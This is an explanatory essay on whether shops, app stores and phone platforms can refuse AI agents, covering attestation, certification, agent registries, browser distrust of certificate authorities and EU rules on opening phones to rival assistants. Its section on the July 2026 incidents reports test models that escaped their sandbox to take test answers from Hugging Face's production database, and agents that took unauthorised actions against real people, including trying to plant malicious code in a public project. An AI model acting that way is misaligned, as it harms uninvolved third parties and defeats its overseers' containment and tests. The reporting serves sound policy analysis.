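# Refusing connections to unsafe AI systems: platform access, attestation and openness

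## What it means to refuse an AI system a connection

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as browsing, buying or sending messages. Almost everything an agent does happens on systems that other people run, and those people can decline to deal with it. This is called exclusion, which means refusing to connect with an AI system or withdrawing an existing connection.

Suppose a customer asks the assistant on her phone to reorder last week's groceries. The assistant has to find the old order, fill a basket, choose a delivery slot and pay. There are six points at which somebody can stop it:

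- The maker of the phone's operating system can withhold functions the assistant needs, such as reading the screen or opening the shop's app. (The European Union's decision on Android concerns access at this level.)
- The app store can decline to list the assistant, or remove it later.
- The shop can block the assistant's requests to its website, or put a puzzle in front of them that only humans should pass.
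- The shop may also run a tool server, an interface built for agents with functions such as "add to basket", and can reject the assistant there.
- Another agent, say one that sells delivery slots for a courier firm, can break off the exchange.
- The payment network can turn down the transaction after everyone else has agreed.

These refusals differ a great deal in reach. If one shop blocks the assistant, the customer can try another shop. If the operating system does, the assistant loses every shop at once. The parties also see different things. The operating system can tell which app is running, while the payment network sees a card, a merchant and an amount. The shop is in the worst position: as Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes it, servers see an intermediary and lose sight of the user behind it. (Cloudflare runs a network that carries and filters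 traffic for websites.)

Refusing an agent at one point can also push it to another. An assistant refused by the tool server may open the ordinary website and click through it like a person, which makes the assistant harder to spot. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) warned in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that the time to steer agents towards separate entrances was before they learned to use human ones well.

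A platform is a service or operating system that others must connect to in order to reach its users, data or functions. A protocol is a shared set of technical rules that separate systems use to exchange messages. Interoperability is the ability of systems from different makers to work together. For example, it lets an assistant from one company order from a shop that has no contract with that company. An agent's counterparty is the platform, business, person or other agent it interacts with.

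*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that plans, acts, observes the result and repeats. By this definition, a shopping assistant that picks another brand when the oat milk is out of stock is an agent, unlike a script that orders the same basket every Friday. The difference matters to the shop because an observer could mostly list in advance what older automation would do (Tang and Saadé, 2026, *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*), but nobody can do this for an agent.

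### How much traffic this concerns

On 30 September 2026, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* reported that more than half of the traffic reaching sites on its network was automated, with AI agents the fastest-growing part. More than 20% of the web uses Cloudflare's network, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*.

Cloudflare estimated that bots generate 57.5% of webpage requests and overtook humans in June 2026, while the French security group Thales put their share at 53% and dated the change to 2023 (Fortune, 2026). There is no standard way to measure bot traffic, and no company sees the whole web. Both companies also sell protection against bots.

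"Automated" is a far wider category than "agent". It includes search indexers, price scrapers and programs that collect text for training AI models. Weiss and colleagues report that, among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, training accounted for 52% of requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. None of these figures gives the share of traffic that comes from assistants carrying out tasks for a customer, but they do show that a website can no longer treat automated visitors as the exception.

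### Two protocols and what they leave open

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. The application connects to servers, which offer functions that the AI model can call. In a shopping example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes, the model creates a basket, receives an identifier for it, and passes that identifier back when adding an item. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the software kits for building on MCP.

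The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves most of the checking to the software at each end of the connection. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes permission checks optional. The project's July 2026 changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) says that clients "should" identify themselves on each request, but they choose the name they give. The project's overview tells applications to get the user's explicit consent before calling any tool, but says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

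The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) applies when the assistant deals with the courier's agent instead of a tool. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, it lets agents from different makers discover each other's capabilities and manage shared tasks without access to each other's internals. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as a file containing the agent's identity, capabilities, address and authentication requirements.

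The 2025 specification from the A2A Protocol project requires servers to authenticate every request, but it leaves obtaining credentials outside the protocol and lets each implementer decide what a caller may do. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) quotes the current draft, which says the protocol does not define the scope, lifetime or revocation of credentials that an agent obtains when a task pauses for permission. An agent's maker can sign its card. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* cautions that a valid signature shows who signed the card and that nobody has altered it. The signature is not evidence that the agent is safe.

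### Identity, authentication, authorisation, attestation, certification

People use these five words loosely, and many arguments about refusing agents go wrong because one side means the first word and the other means the last.

An agent has several identities: the model, the company that operates it, the particular copy working on this order, and the customer. Chan and colleagues call the working copy an agent instance, which has its own history and tools. Linking that instance to a legal person is a further step, which they call identity binding. The customer's name can stay private even then. The shop might learn only that some real person is responsible for the order, or an intermediary might hold the name and release it in a dispute.

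Authentication means checking that a claimed identity is true. For example, the company behind the assistant might sign each request with a secret key, and the shop would verify the signature.

Authorisation determines what the agent may do, and in the grocery task it comes from both the customer and the shop. The customer authorises the assistant to spend up to £80 on food, and the shop authorises it to use the basket and the checkout. Reid and colleagues define authorisation as the first kind, a mandate from the principal (the person or organisation the agent acts for). A shop that refuses an agent is usually withholding the second kind. Because the two are separate, the assistant can meet all of the shop's conditions while breaking the customer's instructions, and the shop may have no way of noticing.

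Attestation is a claim about the agent, such as which model it runs, that the shop can check without taking the agent's word for it. Remote attestation, the hardware version, is a signed statement of what software a distant machine has loaded.

Certification is a named body's judgement, after assessment, that the agent meets stated conditions, such as always asking the customer before paying. Chan and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include claims by developers and users. The narrower sense is more useful here, because a wary shop needs more than a developer's claims about its own product. Even a sound certificate covers only what its issuer examined. The certificates behind secure websites, for example, verify who owns a domain name but not the quality of the goods sold there.

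### Four grounds for refusal

The simplest reason to refuse a connection is that the agent is unidentified, either because it gives no name or because nobody can trust the name it gives. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare*, a column on machine traffic, reported that the largest "AI crawler" on his own site was a program scanning for credentials under a nonprofit's name. This is only one site, but it shows how easy it is to use a false name. A filter based on names alone would have blocked the nonprofit. An agent can overcome this objection by proving who it is.

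A second ground for refusing a connection is bad behaviour. Refusing on this ground requires a record tied to a lasting identity, or the offender can return under another name. Internet addresses are a poor substitute because, as Chan and colleagues note, they change and several users may share one.

A platform must also decide whether to blame the assistant or its user for misuse. Lee explains in *The age of agents* that Cloudflare has long vetted helpful bots by whether they are open about who they are and what they do. That worked when bots acted only for their owners. Now individual users direct bots too, so the same assistant may reorder groceries for one person and test stolen card numbers for another. A shop that bans the assistant to stop the thief also turns away the honest customer. The shop could avoid this by treating each instance separately, provided it can tell them apart.

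Sometimes the shop knows whose agent is calling and has no complaint about its conduct, but nobody has shown that the agent is safe. It might, for example, obey malicious instructions hidden in a product description. Refusing the agent for this reason shifts the burden of proof onto it. Chan and colleagues sketch a certification system that could do this at scale by warning others away from agents that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers flag websites without encryption. They reason that limiting an agent's interactions limits the harm it can do. They concede that it may be difficult to put useful bounds on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint. If so, a shop that insists on strict proof will admit no agents, and the question is how much evidence short of proof should be enough.

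The last ground is distrust of the agent's origin, meaning its developer, its country or the company that hosts it. A retailer might turn away an assistant that a competitor built, and a government office might turn one away because of where its developer is based. Unlike the other three grounds, this one is beyond the agent's power to change. It is also the easiest ground to abuse, since a platform with its own assistant has an obvious motive to treat all others as suspicious.

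### The sequence of a refusal

Every refusal follows the same six steps, though the refusing party may do some of them badly or leave them empty.

1. The assistant makes a claim. Its request carries a name, and perhaps a statement that it acts for an existing customer.
2. The shop looks for evidence: a signature, an access token, a certificate or, failing those, the speed and pattern of the clicks.
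3. The shop applies a rule, such as "known assistants may order, unknown ones may only browse".
4. The shop enforces the rule. It can publish a robots.txt file, which asks crawlers to stay away from certain pages and depends on their goodwill, or it can block requests in the network, which Weiss and colleagues (whose employer sells the blocking) call far more effective.
5. The customer, or the company behind the assistant, appeals.
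6. Whoever issued a key, certificate or permission revokes it, meaning that they cancel it before it would have expired. This is how an agent that once got in comes to be shut out.

Appeal is the easiest step to forget, but the error rates of bot detection suggest that it matters. The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web* cites a University of Bamberg study in which existing bot detection misjudged 7% to 15% of real traffic. At those rates, a shop with 10,000 genuine visitors would misjudge 700 to 1,500 of them. A person can solve a puzzle page and carry on, which is a crude form of appeal, but an assistant acting honestly for that person has no obvious equivalent.

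Revocation matters because agents change. An assistant that a shop approved in March may run on a different model by June. Tang and Saadé therefore recommend treating authorisation as a revocable process that responds to observed behaviour, rather than as a one-time decision.

### Narrower access

The rule in step three can allow partial access. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) supports this through scopes, which are named permissions. Its authorisation rules include examples that separate reading files from writing them. A request with no valid token gets the standard web error code 401, while one that exceeds the token's scopes should get a 403 and the name of the missing permission. The client can then ask the user for that permission. A shop could use this to let any customer's assistant look up past orders but require a further permission to place a new one.

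The customer's bank could also cap the assistant's spending at £80 a week, whatever the shop allows. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server answer a call with a question for the user, so a shop could ask the user to confirm the total. The release notes give the example of a server that asks for confirmation before deleting three files. Chan and colleagues propose agent channels, which keep agent traffic separate from human traffic, so that a shop could close its agent channel during an attack and continue serving people.

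Site owners already have coarser versions of this. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* describes separate controls for search crawlers, agents carrying out tasks and crawlers that gather training data. Cloudflare has also proposed readable names for agents, which would show a merchant the organisation behind each one. Search Engine Journal reports that declaring a name would be optional, but businesses could favour agents that do so.

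Verifying an agent's identity matters less when the agent gets only partial access. A shop risks very little by letting an anonymous agent read its prices, so it can save strict checks for purchases. But read-only access can still cause harm. A past grocery order shows where the customer lives and what she eats, and an agent that can read it and also send messages elsewhere can leak those details without buying anything.

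## The case for shutting out agents that cannot show they are safe

Even a shop that grants only narrow access has to decide what an agent must prove before it can buy anything. The strictest answer is to refuse any connection to an agent that cannot show it is safe. Few people go quite that far. The view's supporters are mostly a small, overlapping group of AI governance researchers, many of whom would accept less than full proof or would refuse agents only where the stakes are high. Taken together, their proposals still make a serious argument for exclusion.

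The central claim, made in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, is that if counterparties can choose to deal only with agents certified for desirable properties, developers will have an incentive to build such agents and users to choose them. Chan and colleagues call this a race to the top. Suppose the large grocers sell only to assistants certified to delete card details after each order. A developer whose assistant keeps the details would add deletion to regain access to those grocers, which would also benefit customers of shops with no such rule.

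Chan and colleagues present this as a possibility and have no experiment showing that it happens. They also want certificates to cover only what somebody can feasibly establish about an agent, such as the tools it can use, how far it may act without human review, and how it handles sensitive information.

### Who bears the harm, and who sees it

When an agent pays with a stolen card, the shop may lose both the goods and the money. In *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (2024), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield asks whom the injured party could sue. The shop could sue whoever set the agent going, but that person may be hard or expensive to find because no specific rule makes them disclose who they are. Even if the shop finds them, courts mostly hold people responsible for what they should have foreseen, and an agent's conduct is difficult to foresee. *An Economy of AI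 Agents* (2025) adds that it is unclear how reliably users will be able to control their agents. If compensation is this uncertain, a shop has good reason to refuse the agent.

The shop may also notice harm that the developer misses. Chan and colleagues point out that a company running one agent does not see what happens after that agent passes malicious instructions to another company's agent. When people run agents on their own computers, no company monitors them. Reid and colleagues also warn of failures between agents that are outside any single organisation's control.

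Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, imagine an agent that gathers recommendations for its user, then malfunctions and floods discussion forums with spam. One forum can cancel the agent's access key, but the agent moves to the next. If it carried the same ID everywhere, the company running it would receive several complaints about the same agent and could shut it down.

### The incidents of July 2026

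Supporters of exclusion can now point to real cases. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Its own monitoring caught the intrusion, and its analysts worked through a log of more than 17,000 events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure, when Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts.

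OpenAI (2026) traced the intrusion to several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. It had been testing their ability to attack computer systems, and for the test it had made them less likely to refuse such work and left off the filters that its public products use. The test environment gave the models no direct internet access, but they escaped it and took test answers from Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity, but the incident still shows that a victim can detect an agent's intrusion as it happens and not know whom to hold responsible.

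The other case involves the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

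AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so the agents ran under different conditions from the models the public uses. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted limits. AISI found no real-world harm as a result of the agents' behaviour, and it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks of this kind more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had.

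Both incidents began in tests with safeguards removed, so they reveal little about how often an ordinary assistant misbehaves. They do support the point about who bears the harm, since neither Hugging Face nor the software maintainer had any part in the tests. (Whether a certificate requirement would have stopped either incident is a separate question.)

### Registration, with buyers checking

A platform can change its rules on the day it learns of a danger, while legislatures take much longer. By mid-2025, US state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills, but Hadfield (2026) observes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that little regulation had resulted. One reason she gives is that the technology moves too fast for lawmakers to specify in detail what developers should do.

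Lawmakers would have less to do under Hadfield's proposal. They would create a register of agents and require anyone transacting with an agent to check that it is registered. Nobody could lawfully do business with an unregistered agent. At present, Hadfield wrote in 2024, AI agents "can set up shop wherever and whenever they like". Similar checks already exist elsewhere: employers have to check that new staff may work in the country, and banks have to check that a company is properly registered before opening an account for it.

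Placing the duty on the buyer spreads enforcement across thousands of businesses, so one regulator does not have to find every agent. It also covers foreign developers, who would need to register to sell in the country even if its courts could not easily reach them. The government also gains what Hadfield calls an "off-switch". If it cancels a registration, the agent fails its next check and quickly loses most of its economic value. This would work only if counterparties could check the register continually. In her parallel proposal for registering AI models, Hadfield suggests that buyers might check each time they call a model.

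Supporters can extend the same reasoning to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A regulator has little control over a copy on a private computer, but the copy can buy groceries only if a grocer will deal with it. The argument is weaker when the model does not deal with an outside party. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check the registration of an open-weight model that it downloads only for internal use.

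In a 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues warn that ID requirements could lock honest people who run their own agents out of services, or force them to use a company-run agent. They suggest issuing IDs automatically, as Let's Encrypt does with website certificates. They also concede that people could lend their IDs, or use an agent with an ID to buy something for somebody else, much as adults buy alcohol for minors.

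Registration shows who is responsible for an agent but does not establish that the agent is safe. Hadfield expects rules about training and conduct to follow, and the threat of losing registration would give those rules force. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes a three-tier register modelled on company law, with limited liability as a reward for joining. The basic tier would give each agent a unique identifier. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the standard tier would also record the agent's function, the company responsible for deploying it, its data access and its degree of autonomy. The European Union has taken a first step by requiring registration from providers of a narrow class of high-risk AI systems.

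The newest version of the idea is milder than the original. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from a workshop that August, in which a registry gives each agent an identifier like a licence plate. The registry keeps the responsible person's name private unless something goes wrong. A shop could ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask for more details, such as which model the agent uses and what it is authorised to do.

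This design needs no new law, but it drops the requirement that everyone check, so an unregistered agent could still trade with anyone who chose not to. The three authors want stricter requirements for actions such as opening bank accounts or renting AI chips, but they warn that overly tight limits on payments could drive agents into less regulated finance, including cryptocurrency.

### When a certificate pays

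Whether a race to the top begins depends partly on what a certificate costs. The figures below are invented to illustrate the incentive.

Suppose a developer earns *v* a year from the services its agent connects to. A share *s* of that income lies behind gates that require a certificate, and the certificate costs *c* a year. Without one, the developer loses *s* × *v*. Certifying therefore pays when:

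*s* × *v* > *c*, or equivalently *s* > *c* / *v*

If a developer's income *v* is $50 million and a certificate's cost *c* is $2 million, the developer gains from certifying only if more than 4% of its income comes from services that require a certificate. At 3% it would pay $2 million to protect $1.5 million, so it does not certify, but at 10% it would protect $5 million, so it does. A developer with an income of $1 million would lose money on a $2 million certificate even if every service required one. At a price of $20,000, its threshold would be 2%.

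This assumes that an agent without a certificate loses all of the gated income. Some agents could still get in by using the ordinary website as a person would. If the larger developer could keep half of its gated income this way, its threshold would double to 8%.

Requiring certificates makes agents safer only if an unsafe agent costs more to certify than a safe one. Suppose two developers each earn $50 million. The careful one can certify its agent for $2 million, but the careless one would have to spend $10 million because its agent needs rebuilding before it can pass. If services that require a certificate account for between 4% and 20% of each developer's income, only the careful developer certifies. Above 20%, the careless developer also gains by rebuilding its agent, which is the race to the top that Chan and colleagues have in mind.

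If the certifier checks nothing, both developers pay the same fee and the incentive to improve disappears. Something like this happened with TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but, according to Chan and colleagues, often did not carry out the checks it claimed to make. They also cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman that found evidence that certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Chan and colleagues propose oversight of certifiers as a remedy, but this requires another body to assess them.

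### Why one shop cannot do much alone

Now suppose that one grocer accounts for 0.5% of the developer's $50 million income. If that grocer requires a certificate, it puts $250,000 of the income at risk. Certifying would cost the developer $2 million, so the developer does nothing, and the grocer loses orders to competitors that still admit the agent.

Nine grocers of the same size would put $2.25 million at risk, enough to make certifying worthwhile for the developer. But each grocer could win extra orders by dropping the requirement while the others kept it. If one did, the remaining eight would put exactly $2 million at risk, and the developer would no longer gain by certifying.

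A platform that accounts for 10% of the developer's income could succeed alone, which is why large companies matter so much to the case for exclusion. Chan and colleagues expect that such companies could encourage the use of agent IDs by dealing less with agents that lack them, and that governments could require IDs for large financial transactions. Hadfield's legal duty to check would solve the coordination problem more directly, because no grocer could gain by dropping the requirement.

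Coordination could also let a dominant company shut out competitors by refusing to recognise their IDs or certificates, as Chan and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper. They also worry that a poor standard could be hard to replace once everyone depends on it. Their example is the system that directs traffic between the internet's networks, in which networks can advertise a route to any other without proving they have one. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally brought it down worldwide. A version with verifiable routes exists, but network operators have been slow to adopt it.

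### What happened when browsers withdrew trust

Web browsers are the best precedent for enforcing a standard through refusal. Secure websites get their certificates from organisations called certificate authorities, and browser makers decide which authorities to trust. If a browser maker stops trusting one, visitors to websites it certified see a warning page, and those websites have to get certificates from another authority.

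In 2011 an intruder issued false certificates through DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. De Tomas Colatin's *DigiNotar (2011)* cites an incomplete list of 531, including certificates for Google, Facebook and Microsoft. False certificates can help an attacker impersonate a website and intercept its users' traffic. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, suggests that the attack affected around 300,000 users in Iran. The estimate is based on requests to check whether certificates were still valid, and ENISA warns that attackers could have faked or blocked some of those requests.

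DigiNotar had found and revoked some of the false certificates six weeks earlier without telling Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, although some were for Mozilla's own website. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) lists this failure and the unknown extent of the breach among the reasons for removing DigiNotar completely. Mozilla's *Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates* (2011) explains that, even after the removal, Firefox could still accept DigiNotar's certificates if another authority had vouched for them. Mozilla therefore added an explicit block, and DigiNotar later went bankrupt.

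Symantec was a much bigger authority, and browser makers took longer to remove it. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Symantec had issued numerous certificates that broke industry rules, and had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight despite having known for some time about those organisations' security problems. Chrome was due to stop trusting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 in April 2018, and the remaining certificates from Symantec's old system that October. Symantec announced it would sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. *Symantec Legacy PKI*, from Chromium, the project behind Chrome, attributes the decision to a consensus across browsers, so website owners could not avoid the problem by recommending a different browser to visitors.

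In 2024, Google decided to stop trusting new certificates from Entrust because of a long record of smaller failures. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) describes six years of broken rules and unmet promises to improve. Sectigo's *Google to distrust Entrust SSL/TLS certificates* (2024), written by a competitor, points to long delays in revoking certificates. Google continued to accept existing certificates and rejected only those that Entrust issued after 11 November 2024. According to SSL2BUY, which sells certificates, Entrust then stopped operating as an independent certificate authority and partnered with another, SSL.com.

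These cases show that a few browser makers can enforce a standard without a new law, even against a large company. The browser makers also learned to do it with less disruption to websites. But the evidence that refusal improves behaviour across an industry is weaker. Google's record of Entrust's failures covers six years, beginning around 2018, the year Chrome finished removing Symantec. Seeing a larger competitor lose browsers' trust did not prevent Entrust's own failures.

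The spread of encrypted websites is better evidence for a race to the top. Chan and colleagues note that encryption gradually became normal without a central authority enforcing it, as its benefits became better known and browser makers, search engines and others pushed for it. In terms of the earlier calculation, *s* was high because a few browsers reached most visitors, and services such as Let's Encrypt kept *c* low.

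### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

A certificate authority checks whether somebody controls a domain name, which it can establish at the time. An agent's certifier would often have to judge how the agent will behave later, in situations nobody has tested. The certifier's mistakes would also be harder to prove. Google can say for certain that it never requested a particular certificate, but an agent that makes one bad purchase may still be within the error rate that its certifier accepted. Chan and colleagues warn that certificates could create a false sense of security if certifiers cannot verify what they vouch for.

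The information behind a certificate can also fall out of date as an agent changes. Chan and colleagues (2024) give the example of GPT-4. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of the model but had not updated the document describing the system since the original release.

The browser makers were also refusing certifiers, and the affected websites could buy a certificate from another authority without changing how they worked. A developer whose agent fails a safety check may have to retrain or redesign it, which costs far more. There is also no established group of agent certifiers to turn to instead. The decision to refuse would fall to thousands of separate shops, which could lose sales by refusing.

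Another difference is that a browser acts for the person using it, and its warnings protect that person. Google let businesses override its decision on Entrust by trusting the authority on their own computers. When a shop refuses an assistant, it rejects software that acts for the customer, and the customer has no setting to override the decision.

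## The case for letting users connect the agent they choose

The opposing position is that a grocer willing to serve a customer should also serve her through the assistant she chooses. She has an account and may order anything the grocer sells, and the assistant is software she uses to place the order. On this view, the grocer should have no more say over which assistant she uses than over which browser.

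This idea is older than AI agents. Engineers have long called a browser a "user agent", and W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026), a draft from the web's main standards body, also applies the term to AI systems that act for a person. Under the draft, such software must protect its user, be honest and loyal to them, and not obstruct a switch to a competitor. In *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story*, Mark Nottingham explains how browsers already protect people. Without them, people might have to install a separate program from each company they dealt with, and each program could run without restrictions on their computer.

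The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, applied this reasoning to agents after Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant. According to EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026), which Mozilla joined, when a customer uses Comet on Amazon, the browser runs on her own computer and fetches the page. The assistant reads the page there and may send the customer's instructions and some of the page's content to Perplexity's servers, which work out the next step. Those servers never contact Amazon or receive her password. EFF concludes that the customer is the one visiting Amazon. EFF reports that the Ninth Circuit appeals court has since accepted that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

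This reasoning depends on the assistant's design. An earlier Perplexity feature let subscribers use their Amazon accounts through systems that Perplexity managed, according to PPC Land's *Why major publishers are backing Amazon against Perplexity's AI spoofing*. It is harder to call a visit made that way the customer's own.

In a complaint quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of making Comet identify itself as Google Chrome. The user's-tool argument doesn't require such disguise, since a customer could be free to choose her assistant and still have to declare that she is using one. But a shop can easily block an assistant that identifies itself, so developers have a reason to hide theirs unless shops agree not to block assistants merely for being assistants.

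The main disagreement is over whether a customer's permission for an assistant to use a shop should also count as the shop's permission. The user's-tool argument is that it should. This is easy to accept when the assistant does only what the customer could do by hand, but harder when it checks every price in the shop once a minute or skips the advertisements that pay for a free page. A publishers' association whose members include The Washington Post supported Amazon because journalism depends on income from advertising and subscriptions. Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, favour open access but accept this concern, and would have agents pay the same fees and respect the same limits on use as other software.

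Mozilla's *Anti-hacking laws should not be used to lock up the open internet* objects to using a law against computer break-ins to control how people read public websites, and acknowledges that agents raise other difficult policy questions. This position is also narrower than claiming that users have a right to connect anything.

### Disabled users and researchers

EFF argues that if websites could forbid any tool that changes how a page looks or works, they could forbid password managers and the screen readers that blind customers use to turn webpages into speech. It cites a legal threat that Facebook sent in 2020 to the developers of the Friendly Social Browser, which let people customise their view of Facebook. That case was not about disability, so it shows how broadly a company might use such a power, but it is not evidence that companies are blocking screen readers.

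An exemption for assistive software would be hard to apply to general-purpose assistants, since a shop can't tell whether a customer needs one because she is blind or is using it to save time. The shop would have to ask about her disability or trust unverified information from the assistant.

Researchers also need to use websites in ways the owners may dislike. EFF describes how ProPublica's journalists wrote a program that imitated an Amazon customer without Prime, and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many customers. Another study used automated browsers to send enquiries to Airbnb hosts, who were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names. A company that could refuse all such software could prevent people from checking its conduct. The Knight First Amendment Institute adds that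 research tools often rely on volunteers who share access to their accounts, much as Perplexity's customers do.

But website operators may be unable to tell software that collects evidence of discrimination from software that sends spam. Marro and Torr cite AkiraBot, a program that used an OpenAI model to write messages and got past CAPTCHAs to spam more than 80,000 websites. Legal protection for research would help the journalists without requiring websites to admit every agent.

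### How platforms can shut out competing assistants

A company that controls a phone's operating system can make its own assistant win even if customers would prefer another. Bostoen and Krämer (2025), in *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, call this foreclosure of AI agents. (DMA stands for the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires very large platforms, called gatekeepers, to give competitors certain kinds of access. The think tank behind the report had support from Meta and Qualcomm for the project.)

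Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, explains what an assistant needs from the phone. The customer has to be able to summon it, and it has to see what she is doing, act in other apps and use the phone's processing power. When Scott Morton wrote, Google's Android reserved important features at every one of these stages for Google's own services:

- Holding down the home button opened Google's tools and showed them what was on the screen.
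- A dedicated chip listened for "Hey Google" but was closed to other companies' wake words.
- Only one assistant at a time could search the central store of data from the customer's apps.
- Only Google's Gemini could use the built-in channels for operating other apps.
- Google kept the system service that runs its AI model on the phone for its own products.

Most people carry one phone, so a better assistant with worse access has no other way to reach them. Scott Morton compares this with search, where Google paid tens of billions of dollars a year to be the default on phones and browsers. This kept competitors from getting the queries they needed to improve. Scott Morton acknowledges that AI companies now compete strongly and that nobody yet knows whether Google will try to shut them out. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open these features to competitors.

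Retailers have a similar incentive. EFF points out that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon. An outside assistant could find the same product for less elsewhere, unless Amazon blocks it. EFF cites an estimate that airlines' efforts to undermine fare comparison services cost US consumers $7.3 billion a year and raise some fares by more than 20%. Blocking assistants may have a smaller effect in markets where prices are easier to compare by hand than airfares are.

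Closed systems also have benefits. *The Agentic Economy* (2025) notes that a company controlling which agents can interact could filter out fraudulent ones, help customers find good ones and insure them against an agent's mistakes. An open network would need other ways to establish trust. Amazon and Google could provide these benefits without banning every competitor, but each would have to spend money checking competitors' agents.

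Marro and Torr expect agents to weaken these barriers regardless of what platforms want. Companies have traditionally had to write and maintain software for each service they connect to. An agent can translate between two services' data formats. It can also use a service's website as a person would if the service has no API. On WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, agents' success rate rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people.

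This works better on the web than on a phone, where the operating system controls whether one app can read or click inside another. Website operators can also retaliate. Marro and Torr describe how Cloudflare sends suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages full of nonsense, and they warn that websites may adopt puzzles that are harder for people to solve. Those puzzles would probably hurt customers with disabilities most.

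### Privacy and the incumbents' security objections

A customer may want another assistant because she distrusts the one that came with her phone. Colville (2026), in *Google and Apple’s Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy*, argues that open phones would let people choose assistants that process data on the device, or ones designed for children. (George Colville works at the Open Markets Institute, which studies market concentration and corporate power.)

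Google and Apple reply that this access is dangerous. Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* warns that outside apps would gain powerful permissions without the vetting that phone makers now help provide. The risks Apple (2026) lists include a phone accidentally recording people while it waits for a spoken command.

Colville asks why Apple permits outside AI systems on Macs if they are too dangerous for the iPhone, and why it can't let iPhone users decide which apps and data each assistant may use. Desktop computers have been open to outside software for decades without the breakdown that Apple and Google predict, and malicious apps have repeatedly got into the two companies' closed app stores. Colville accepts, however, that openness gives attackers more opportunities.

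The Mac comparison shows that people can tolerate an open system. It is weaker evidence about assistants that read a customer's messages and act on them, because most older desktop programs could not wrongly treat a sentence in an email as an instruction.

Colville also argues that Google and Apple have a commercial interest in making openness sound dangerous. Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI*, agrees that regulators should test the companies' claims, but adds that the test must be able to confirm a security objection as well as reject it, since a company can profit from a warning that is true. Bologa would apply the same scrutiny to the safeguards on the company's own assistant, because a platform that exempts itself has a much weaker case for keeping others out.

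Choosing another provider doesn't guarantee privacy either. To rearrange a meeting, the new assistant needs the same calendar and emails as the old one, so one more company may see them. Some people choose a phone because they trust its protections, and Bologa argues that they should be able to try other assistants without unknowingly giving up those protections.

### Who controls the assistant

Letting people connect their own agents could also prevent a few companies from controlling what everyone sees and does online. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) warn that agents owned by dominant platforms would probably increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave those platforms. They want user-controlled "agent advocates", and say these would require public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns.

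Some customers may make their own agents. A Lawfare article predicts that most people will soon be able to generate custom software cheaply, but that platforms will block any that conflicts with their aims. A rule that admitted only established companies' assistants would exclude this software however well it worked, and the cost of a certificate could exclude it too.

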